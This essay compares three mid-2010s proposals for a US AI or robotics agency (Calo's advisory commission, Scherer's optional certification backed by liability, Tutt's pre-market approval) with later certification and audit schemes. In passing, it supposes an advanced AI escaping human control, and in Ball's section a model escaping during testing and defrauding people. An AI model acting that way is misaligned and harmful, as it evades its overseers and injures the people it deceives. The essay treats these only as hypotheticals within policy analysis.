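# Andrew Tutt's FDA for algorithms compared with Ryan Calo's and Matthew Scherer's proposals for an AI agency

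## The problem in the mid-2010s and Calo's advisory robotics commission

Between 2014 and 2017, three American lawyers each proposed a new federal body for intelligent machines. In September 2014, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small Federal Robotics Commission that would advise the rest of government but write no rules of its own. In spring 2016, Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers could decline the review, but those whose systems passed would face less liability in court. Andrew Tutt, who posted a draft in March 2016 and published the article in 2017, wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies may sell them. Tutt's agency could keep certain algorithms off the market until it approved them.

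American law has two broad ways of dealing with a dangerous product. Ex ante regulation controls the product before anyone gets hurt, by setting standards or requiring agency approval before sale. Ex post regulation responds after the harm, through lawsuits and penalties. Injured people rely mainly on tort liability, a court-enforced duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. For some products and activities, courts instead apply strict liability, which requires the defendant to pay even if it took reasonable care.

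Software that learns fits badly into this scheme. Reasonable care depends on what the defendant could have foreseen, but people often buy a learning system because it will do something they would not have thought of. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) gave the example of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought because its robots arrange warehouses in a way no human would. He also described a bot by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lives, he would not be liable under many criminal statutes, because they require intent.

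Calo feared that once such systems could injure people, rather than just make stray purchases, there would be more and more victims without perpetrators. He also worried that people who never paid for the harm their robots did would use them too much, while others might avoid useful robots for fear of liability they could not predict. Strict liability would ease part of the problem, since victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but someone would still have to work out which of the many people behind a machine caused the accident.

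The government's knowledge of the subject was also scattered across agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dealt with drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dealt with high-speed trading algorithms. In Calo's judgement, the SEC was no closer to an answer than it had been just after the "flash crash" of 2010. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years on "cognitive radio", radios that choose their own frequency and power. Calo called this effort as a whole "hopelessly piecemeal". Agencies were criticised for slowness, but some critics thought the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly. They objected that it had treated robotic surgery as a kind of keyhole surgery, when a robot can glitch and leave the patient under anaesthetic while the team switches to manual surgery.

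### Toyota, Nevada and the case for a commission

Calo's white paper opens with Toyota, whose customers alleged that their cars had accelerated on their own, causing deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, a possible mechanical cause. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic fault. The safety agency lacked the expertise, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared Toyota's software in February 2011.

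Calo argued that borrowing experts from another agency, NASA, had worked for one car under extraordinary circumstances, but that NASA could not keep doing it once driverless cars arrived with far more complex software.

Nevada had no experts to borrow when it passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011. The legislature defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term covered any substitution of artificial intelligence for a human operator. That included cars already on sale with crash-avoidance systems that braked automatically. The law would have put heavy obligations on those cars, so the state had to repeal it and write a new definition.

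In 2014 Calo attributed the problem with Nevada's driverless-car law to lack of expertise. When he retold the story to Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, he added that Google had brought the idea to Nevada, and that lawmakers had taken Google's car, in which the computer does everything, as the model for all driverless cars. Luxury carmakers then discovered that lane correction and self-parking might require special plates and a $10 million bond. The problem in this version is somewhat different, in that legislators who hear from one company tend to write a law that fits that company's product. An engineer in Washington can help only if legislators think to consult one.

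Why treat cars, drones and surgical machines as one subject at all? Calo's reason was that robots share three properties which earlier technology lacked, at least in combination:

- **Embodiment.** A robot acts on the world physically, so its errors can break bones. Americans had put up with a good deal of harm from the internet (to privacy and security, for instance), and Calo thought they would have to strike a new balance for "software that can touch you".
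- **Emergence.** Robots increasingly do useful things that their operators could not have predicted, which is the difficulty for tort and criminal law described above.
- **Social meaning.** People react to robots as though a person were present. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot. Law sorts the world into persons and things, and robots blur the line.

Social meaning is an important part of Calo's argument. A driverless car might be better than human drivers at avoiding both shopping carts and strollers, yet still choose wrongly when it meets one of each at once. A single headline about that accident could end autonomous driving in the United States, and road deaths would go back up. Calo blamed the same neglect of social meaning for the FAA's early attempt to stay out of drone privacy, which the agency justified by saying its expertise was in safety.

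The properties do not fit all of Calo's examples equally well. A trading algorithm has no physical body, and Calo included it by writing that robots act on the world physically "or at least directly". The three proposals differ on, among other things, whether the agency should be responsible for robots or for algorithms in general.

### What the commission would do

The commission would start as a handful of engineers and computer scientists working next to experts in law and policy. In the Brookings paper (the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it) Calo gave them six tasks:

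1. Channel federal money into basic robotics research.
2. Attract skilled technologists who would otherwise be reluctant to work for the government.
3. Advise other federal agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the SEC on trading algorithms and the FDA on robotic medical devices.
4. Advise federal, state and local lawmakers.
5. Convene people from industry, government, universities and NGOs, at home and abroad, to discuss the effects of robotics and AI on society.
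6. File friend-of-the-court briefs in cases that involve complex interactions between software and hardware.

Calo's commission would make no rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and approve nothing, so a company could bring a robot to market without consulting it. Calo saw dangers in robotics but no need yet for specific rules, let alone a default ban on particular uses, and he thought a full enforcement body would be "deeply inadvisable" at that stage. A few months later he argued again, in Scientific American's *Why We Need a Federal Agency on Robotics*, that rules for roboticists "would be premature".

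The commission is best understood as support for other institutions' regulation, both ex ante and ex post. An FDA reviewer could consult it before a surgical robot goes on sale, and a judge could read its brief after one has hurt somebody. Its weakness is that agencies such as the FAA and the SEC would keep all their powers and could ignore its advice.

### Objections

When Calo presented the idea in public, the usual reaction was disbelief that anyone wanted another federal agency. He granted that agencies can be inefficient and that the industries they oversee can capture them. But that, he wrote, is an old argument about agencies in general and has little to do with robots. Radio, trains and aircraft had all led to new agencies, and it would be odd to suppose that the country had finished creating them. (Several of these precedents are bodies with binding powers, which makes them awkward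 support for a commission that has none.)

Calo openly sympathized with people who feared regulation at such an early stage. He had argued for shielding the makers of open robotic platforms from liability for what users do with them. But he did not accept that regulation and innovation are opposites, and pointed out that Google had lobbied states to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it wanted its cars to be clearly legal.

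Calo considered whether an existing office could do the job and named three candidates: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had employed a serious roboticist for a time, and the Congressional Research Service. He conceded that they could manage in theory, but argued that an office built to set standards, or to serve Congress, would be in an uncomfortable position if it suddenly became adviser to everyone, and that scattering the expertise would make less sense as robotics grew. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), Frank Tobe, who published a robotics trade journal, complained that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses and the existing national roadmap for robotics, and called going it alone a wasted opportunity.

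Calo's white paper is least convincing on why existing offices would not suffice. He shows that a new body would be tidier, but not that a better-funded existing one would fail. He partly recognized this in a footnote, where he wrote that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an expert staff that advised Congress until Congress abolished it in the 1990s, would have been particularly helpful, and that one version of his thought experiment would simply revive it.

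The novelist Cory Doctorow doubted that robots were a separate subject for regulation. He was responding to an earlier law review article by Calo in *Why it is not possible to regulate robots* (The Guardian, 2014). Doctorow argued that a robot is a computer that causes physical change in the world, and that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones we dislike. Rules about what instructions a robot may accept would therefore fail, as rules meant to stop computers from copying films had. He did allow for other kinds of control: public reviews of code, a sort of driving test for self-driving cars, conditions set by insurers, and liability for bad programming practices.

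Calo replied by citing existing law. If a word processor freezes and destroys an important document, the user generally cannot sue the software company, partly because the economic loss doctrine limits tort claims for purely financial harm. That doctrine does not protect the company when a glitch injures someone. Federal law also shields Facebook from liability for much of what its users post, and Calo doubted that an app store would get the same shield if a drone app hurt a bystander. Courts do treat physical injury differently, so he seems to be right on that narrow point. He also argued that even if robots are just computers, they are powerful, they increasingly act without a human in the loop, and few civilian officials understand them. This second argument supports the commission better than the first, but it leaves very little reason to call it a *robotics* commission.

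The libertarian magazine Reason predicted in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* that, whatever Calo intended, commissioners would try over time to expand their budgets and power, and would end up doing to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. One of Calo's own arguments for the commission was that, if robotics became as important as cars or rail travel, the country would want to have in place the "kernel" of an agency that could later "coordinate and regulate the technology in earnest". He had therefore planned for the possibility that the commission would grow into a regulator, which gives readers who oppose that outcome some reason to oppose creating the commission.

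Reason's comparison is poor evidence, however, that advisers turn into regulators, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensing powers from the day it opened. The OTA, a purely advisory body of technical experts, is a much closer match. It acquired no regulatory powers in the roughly twenty years before Congress cut off its funding.

### Calo's later views

Calo eventually dropped his proposal for a commission. Around the time of the 2016 edition of the robotics roadmap, he was still recommending that the government consider one. In Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger*, the proposed commission would also review computational systems to make sure they comply with the law. That task is closer to oversight than anything on the 2014 list, although Calo still called rules premature.

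A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) listed a standalone robotics commission as one option alongside an advisory committee inside an existing department, a revived OTA, larger versions of the congressional and White House offices, and technical staff for each branch of government. Calo did not choose among them. He mentioned Tutt's "FDA for algorithms" as a response to the piecemeal approach, which he now viewed more favorably because it leaves room for experiment. He also rejected the common complaint that law is too slow for technology, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair and deceptive" practices, a standard that does not go out of date when the technology changes. He thought government lacks expertise, and that without it officials either take a company's word or do nothing.

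In July 2024 Calo testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked Congress to re-establish the OTA, fund NIST properly and pass a comprehensive privacy law, but left out the commission (Calo, 2024, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*). Later that month an interviewer asked him whether AI needed its own regulator. He recalled the commission and said he still believed federal expertise was inadequate, but that none of the steps he now favoured involved "a brand new agency that's specific to AI" (Frazier, Calo and Patja, 2024, *Ryan Calo on Protecting Privacy Amid Advances in AI*). He wanted more money for the FTC and NIST, and an end to the requirement that the FTC weigh costs against benefits before it calls a practice unfair, which Congress would have to remove.

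Calo had thought rules premature in 2014, but ten years later he was asking for binding privacy law and a stronger enforcer. He had dropped only his call for a new institution, and his main proposal was now the one about the OTA that he had earlier put in a footnote. In March 2026 he told UW News (*Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book*, 2026) that the country needs "truly top-notch expertise within government". He also defended the states as laboratories for AI law against federal attempts to stop them, but did not ask for a new agency.

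*Institutional Options for Robot Governance* (2015) built directly on Calo's proposal and examined what kinds of government institution robots would need. More recently, Senators McCormick and Hickenlooper introduced a National Commission on Robotics Act. The Robot Report carried praise for the bill from people in the industry, who mostly argued that America needs a strategy to lead in robotics. Calo had made a similar argument in 2014, when he warned that other nations might overtake the United States.

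Calo has become more specific on liability. In a talk about his latest book, Future Knowledge's *Law and Technology*, he discussed AI agents, systems that work through several steps towards a goal and then act, for example by making a stock trade. He would judge their developers by negligence, a more lenient standard than strict liability, if they can show what reasonable care is and that the agents do broad good, such as taking over the forms and phone calls that people now handle unpaid. Developers who cannot show this would have a weaker case against strict liability. This approach would reward safer design with a more lenient standard, the incentive at the center of the agency Scherer proposed in 2016.

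## Scherer's optional certification backed by liability law

Twentieth-century regulators could usually see who was creating a risk and where, because a nuclear plant or chemical works needs land, heavy equipment and workers on site. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) argued that AI research can differ in four ways. It can be discreet, since someone with a laptop can contribute from a dorm room. It can be diffuse, with the people behind a single component scattered around the world. On one day in April 2015, for example, nine users in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. It can be discrete, meaning that people build the parts of a system at different times without coordinating, and may never learn what their part was used in. It is also often opaque, because much commercial software is secret and hard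 to reverse-engineer, whereas mechanics know how a car's roughly 30,000 parts work together.

An agency trying to control such work in advance may be unable to find the people doing it, and firms that dislike its rules can move abroad. Courts have similar trouble dividing the blame afterwards. Scherer also worried that victims could be left with nobody to sue if a court treated what an AI system learned after its sale as a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the maker's conduct and the harm.

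He still thought regulation could work, because the need for money and computing power would probably keep the most advanced research inside large companies. Google, for example, had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014. His prediction has proved fairly accurate. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published nine years after Scherer's proposal, Ball (2025) took it for granted that a small number of firms build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But Ball also expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so, which would make it available to many more people.

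### Who should decide what

Scherer compared what legislatures, courts and agencies do well. Legislatures have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear and whether machines should ever take over military or police decisions. They are bad at technical detail and mostly rely on hearings and lobbyists for it. Courts are good at establishing what happened in one accident, but they get a skewed picture of a technology as a whole because the people it helped don't sue and each side hires experts who support its case. An agency can employ specialists, run its own investigations and act before anyone gets hurt.

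Scherer would have the legislature set aims, the agency judge safety, and the courts allocate blame. He acknowledged the agency's weaknesses. In a young field, the few people who understand the risks can earn far more in industry. Experts on today's AI may misjudge the next kind, and federal rulemaking is so slow that a product can cause harm or become obsolete before a rule is in place. These doubts probably help explain why he did not want the agency to have the power to ban anything.

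### How AIDA would work

Scherer called his model statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA). Its stated purpose would be to make AI safe, secure, controllable by humans and aligned with human interests. It would create an independent agency under a board that the executive appoints and the legislature approves. The board would define "artificial intelligence", but the legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines the scope of the agency's authority. Scherer himself offered only a working definition, which he admitted was circular.

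A developer seeking certification would first test its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. These tests would be exempt from the strict liability that normally applies to uncertified AI. To contain the effects, the rules might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. These restrictions have aged badly, because a cap on computing power could rule out tests of the models that most need them, and a closed environment reveals little about an AI agent designed to work online.

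The developer would then apply, submitting the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment used for testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. (An examiner could learn little from source code alone today, because a modern model's behavior depends mostly on numerical weights set during training.) The agency would run its own tests and compare the system with published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and how humans would keep control of it.

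A certificate could apply only in certain settings or require certain safety procedures. A system certified for cars could get a faster review for aircraft, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shortened process like the FDA's for generic drugs. AIDA would presumptively exempt products already in commercial operation twelve months before its enactment, although the agency could set up a separate review for any that looked dangerous.

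The certificate covers only what the agency examined, so the proposal needs rules for systems that are later modified. A maker could lose its limited liability by selling to a distributor without a license that forbids modifications. If the parties to a lawsuit disagreed about whether a system had been modified, the court would hold a pretrial hearing to decide whether it matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, at what point it had departed from one. For example, if a repair shop rewrote the braking code in a certified driving system and the car then hit someone, the original developer would keep its limited liability, while the shop would face strict liability.

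That rule makes sense for a product that rarely changes, but Ball points out that developers now update their models almost weekly. Unless the shortened review could keep pace, almost every lawsuit over a frontier model would begin with an argument about which version was certified.

### The two liability tracks

If the agency has certified a system, an injured person must prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If every private firm involved is insolvent, a successful plaintiff can claim the unpaid amount from a public fund, which the agency would finance from its fees or congressional appropriations. Whenever a plaintiff wins a negligence suit over a certified system's design, the agency must publish a report like those federal investigators write after plane crashes.

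Companies may also sell systems without a certificate, but they are then strictly liable for the harm those systems cause. The liability is joint and several, so the victim can recover the full damages from any one company that helped develop, distribute, sell or operate the system. That company has to pursue the others for their share.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a system causes $10 million of expected harm a year, and victims can prove negligence in a fifth of it. Without a certificate the developer expects to pay up to $10 million a year, and with one it expects to pay $2 million. Certification therefore saves it up to $8 million, and it should be willing to spend anything less than that on passing the review. (The saving is smaller if other firms in the chain would have paid part of the bill, or if some victims never sue.)

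But unless the review makes the system safer, the victims bear the $8 million loss, because the public fund pays only people who have already proved negligence. The developer's saving also grows with the harm. A system that caused $100 million of harm in the same proportions would save its developer up to $80 million, so the agency would face the most pressure over the most dangerous products.

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, also asked how an agency can certify AI systems as safe if they act in ways their designers cannot foresee. This seems to me the most serious objection to AIDA's design. Victims will struggle to prove negligence for the same harms that careful testing misses, so AIDA would remove strict liability where it is most useful. Limiting certificates to particular settings would help somewhat, but Scherer conceded that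 public operation might be the only way to learn which kinds of AI are harmful. Danaher also doubted that liability would reach loose networks of developers with no commercial product to sell, though he thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing.

Liability also gives a firm little reason to worry about damages it could never pay. Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, the same as before, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $50,000. If victims could prove negligence in a fifth of cases, a certificate would save the firm $40,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of applying.

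Joint and several liability helps when there is a richer company in the chain. A large retailer or cloud provider that might have to pay all the damages has good reason to refuse an uncertified product. But joint liability does nothing if the firm sells directly to its users and they have no money either. The public fund would not help these victims, since it covers only certified systems. Scherer did list the alternative of making companies buy insurance from approved carriers, but an insurer would also have to be able to pay out $10 billion.

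He did not claim that AIDA would be enough for risks on that scale. In his conclusion, he described a stricter regime modeled on the FDA's approval of drugs and wrote that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, "such a rigorous approach might be necessary." This is a large concession because his article had already discussed the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. AIDA is best suited to harms that are frequent and small enough for the responsible companies to pay for them.

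### Later offers of legal protection

Ball's proposal of April 2025 also makes certification optional and rewards it with protection from lawsuits, but private organizations would certify developers. A government commission would license these organizations, and each would publish standards and audit the developers it certifies once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people.

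Ball singles out misuse because he sees AI becoming basic infrastructure. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a phone company does not design what its customers say, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse certain requests. Ball also feared that judges and juries without technical knowledge would end up writing the first standards for AI, one unusual case at a time.

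Under AIDA, developers who stay out would face strict liability. Ball's proposal would leave them under existing law and reduce liability for those who join. Suppose that customer misuse accounts for all the harm in the $10 million example, and that existing law means negligence. A developer outside Ball's scheme would expect to pay $2 million and a certified one close to nothing, so joining would be worth about $2 million, compared with $8 million under AIDA. Ball recognized that the reward has to be generous. He thought some firms might not join if certification only created a presumption that the developer had been careful.

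Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would immediately end protection for every developer it had certified. That gives developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers, but it would also make the commission reluctant to revoke the license of a certifier with several major developers as clients.

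California came close to trying this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, and would have made their certificate a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct. In its analysis, the committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses that were not their fault. It also noted that the organization sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree, both opposed the bill.

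The protection then shrank with each rewrite. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 a certificate created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could overturn with evidence. That gives less protection than it appears to, since plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. In January 2026 McNerney rebuilt the bill around a state commission, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show the presumption disappearing. Later amendments removed the commission as well.

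Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer passed an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. OpenAI supported the law and a companion bill that creates a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime.

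California's law therefore provides for certifiers but omits the incentive Scherer proposed for seeking certification. If few developers volunteer, that will be weak evidence of whether his incentive would have worked.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill that did not rely on certifiers. A developer that published technical documentation about its model would gain immunity from many lawsuits over the model's errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used it in their work. Disclosure is much cheaper than inspection, but the bill would not require anyone outside the company to decide whether the model is safe.

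### Making firms buy oversight

*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a mandatory system, an idea they first circulated in 2019. Governments would set target outcomes, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Ball names an earlier version of the paper as one of his main inspirations. He kept the competing private regulators but made joining voluntary and added the protection from lawsuits.

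Hadfield and Clark want private regulators because they think governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. They want governments to set the goals because otherwise industry would decide how much risk to accept in exchange for efficiency, and they think democratic institutions should make that choice. Scherer had proposed a similar division of work, with a public agency in place of the private regulators.

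Requiring oversight would, at least on paper, cover the firm with $50 million in assets, since it would have to buy oversight however little it could pay in damages. Recent bills that require outside audits do not go that far. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, which the legislature passed that spring, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small firm with a dangerous model would be exempt.

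Rare disasters are difficult for regulatory markets too. Governments are supposed to judge private regulators by their results, which works for fraud or car accidents because they happen often enough to count. If a firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, even an ineffective regulator would probably have a clean record after several decades. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks.

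## Tutt's agency with power to approve algorithms before sale

Andrew Tutt wanted the federal government to acquire that skill and keep it in one agency. He was a Justice Department lawyer, writing in a personal capacity, when he published *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The paper is about machine learning, in which programmers train software on data instead of writing out every step. Such software can fail in ways its makers cannot explain. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, yet it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Its engineers had several guesses about the cause but no ready way to prevent a repeat.

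Despite the title, Tutt described a whole range of powers that Congress could give the agency. Approval before sale is the strongest of them.

### From standards to approval

In its mildest form, the agency would only write standards. It would sort algorithms into types, publish guidance on testing and on making decisions explainable, and suggest how coders, distributors and users should share liability. It could go further and require disclosure. Some companies would have outside organizations certify their code or training data, which would protect trade secrets. Others would have to publish how well an algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies report to the SEC. In some cases the agency could force a company to reveal technical details, overriding state trade-secret law.

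Tutt's agency would have the power to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before they are distributed or sold, a power Scherer chose not to give his agency. The company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions to its approval. In Tutt's example, it approves cruise-control software for highways only. Using that software in a city would be "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Both off-label use and marketing an algorithm without approval could bring legal penalties.

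This is stricter than drug law, which lets doctors prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. It is also hard to apply to a product with no specific intended use. Cruise control has one, but people use the same chatbot for tax advice, computer code and comfort after a divorce.

### Which algorithms would need approval

Tutt expected most algorithms to escape federal scrutiny altogether. To separate them from the rest, he sketched a scale of complexity:

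| Type | Nickname | Tutt's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Fully deterministic: a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Emergent properties make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equated with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

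The scale would filter out very little today because most neural networks belong in Type 2. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose an algorithm agency, but they provide support for this point in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that even the people who train deep networks generally cannot explain the networks' decisions. Her description includes networks that recommend films, which Tutt thought were no cause for concern.

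Type 3 has a different problem. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, when the researchers had told the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona the figures fell to 36% and 38%, and neither model passed reliably. (ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, managed 23%.)

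So the same model could be Type 3 or Type 2 depending on a paragraph of instructions that any user can write. The judges mostly made small talk and often based their verdicts on style. A model that passes can evidently impersonate people, which could help someone commit fraud, but passing is no evidence of sentience and is weak evidence of whether the model could safely run a power grid.

Type 4 has no clear threshold either. Tutt thought self-improving algorithms were probably a long way off, and he did not say how much of the work an algorithm would have to do alone. It is unclear, for example, whether a model would count if it wrote half the code for its successor and engineers checked it.

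The agency must therefore choose which algorithms need approval mainly by how dangerous they are. Complexity is a poor guide to danger even at the bottom of Tutt's scale, since a hand-written program that opens the gates of a dam would be Type 0. Tutt said the agency should consider potential for harm, including harm through misuse, but he offered a scale only for complexity.

### Why one federal agency

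Tutt gave three reasons for treating algorithms differently from most products. Algorithms are complex, so buyers cannot judge the risks for themselves as they might with a ladder. They are opaque, which makes it hard to trace harm to its cause and then to a responsible person. And some are dangerous enough that people would die before lawsuits corrected the problem.

Tutt's example of opacity is software that screens job applicants and turns down too many women. The cause might be a programmer's typo, the training data or discrimination in society that the data reflects. It might also be chance, in which case nobody has discriminated. A court would have to identify the cause before deciding who should pay.

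Tutt considered leaving regulation to the states but found the case for it weak. Algorithms cross state lines easily, and companies would face up to fifty safety standards. Judges adapting old tort rules would move slowly, and lobbyists can capture state legislatures at least as easily as a federal agency.

Leaving algorithms to existing federal agencies was a more serious alternative. Tutt, who drew on Calo's white paper but wanted to regulate algorithms instead of robots, objected that the same program might one day drive a car and fly a plane. Two agencies could then regulate it differently, and neither would learn from the other. He also borrowed an argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). They had found that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in using it, while the FTC had the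 interest but lacked the authority. Tutt expected the same mismatch among agencies that each controlled a small share of the algorithms in use.

He was less clear about what would happen to those agencies. He wrote that a new body would be valuable even if the existing agencies kept primary jurisdiction over their own technologies, but a few pages later he wanted it to have "ultimate authority" over algorithmic safety in every kind of product. The first version is fairly close to Calo's commission with some added powers. Under the second, the new agency could overrule the FAA about the software in an aircraft.

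Thierer and Chilson think the second version would amount to a regulator for the whole economy. They accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but they argue that deciding how much risk to accept in policing or medicine takes knowledge of those fields, which dozens of agencies already have. This is a good objection to giving one agency the final word, but a much weaker objection to sharing engineers and testing laboratories.

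### What the history of the FDA supports

People can find out that a drug or a learning algorithm works before they find out how. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. Tutt concluded that algorithms, like drugs, need controlled trials, and he used the FDA's history to answer people who thought it was too early to create an agency for algorithms.

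In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in sweet-tasting diethylene glycol so that children would swallow it. Diethylene glycol is a poison, normally used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier AI models, the company had checked only the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

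The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. An American company applied in 1960 to sell it. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match even its cursory animal tests, and the birth defects came to light during that year. The company had meanwhile handed out tens of thousands of doses, since the 1938 law let doctors try a new drug on any number of patients if they called it an experiment. Congress then required strictly controlled trials of safety and effectiveness.

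Tutt concluded that Congress should act before algorithms cause a comparable disaster. The two cases support him to different degrees. A basic toxicity test would have shown that elixir sulfanilamide was dangerous, because the FDA already knew that its solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous, but a regulator of algorithms will often not know what to test for.

Thalidomide is the closer parallel. Because the company had the burden of proof, the FDA's reviewers could hold up the drug by rejecting thin evidence, without having to discover the birth defects themselves. But the delay helped only because people in other countries were already taking the drug, so the harm appeared there first. There would be no such warning if a company released software everywhere on the same day, or if every country waited for approval. The "experiments" with thalidomide also point to a possible loophole. If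 an approval law exempted test versions, companies would be tempted to call a product with millions of users a test.

### Proving that a driverless car is safe

Tutt gave sample standards for three kinds of algorithm. The one for driverless cars would require a company to show, with 95% confidence, that its software is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. He took the number from American road deaths in 2012. (It appears to count deaths. One accident can kill several people, so a limit of 1.13 fatal *accidents* is slightly easier to meet than the human record.)

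For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1.13 per 100 million miles and accidents happen independently. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal accident is then e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the rate per mile. This probability falls to the required 5% when *rn* is about 3.0, so the distance is 3.0 divided by the rate.

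In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation for 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover either distance.

The 265-million-mile requirement assumes that the car has no fatal accidents. One would raise it to about 420 million miles, and two would raise it to about 557 million. The standard counts any accident the car is "involved in", so a fatal crash in which a drunk driver hits a stationary robotaxi could add about 155 million miles to the trial. A car twice as safe as the 2012 average would have only about a 22% chance of covering the first 265 million miles without a fatal accident, so it would usually fail Tutt's test at that point.

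Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven that far. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of March, and the total had passed 270 million by the end of June. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but it does not show that they meet Tutt's standard, because that standard depends only on the number of fatal accidents and the 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

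The agency would also have to decide which versions of Waymo's system the 270 million miles count toward. Waymo is on its sixth generation and has begun putting it into a new model of car. If every substantial update counts as a new algorithm, the mileage starts again from zero each time, but if none does, a company could get one version approved and sell another.

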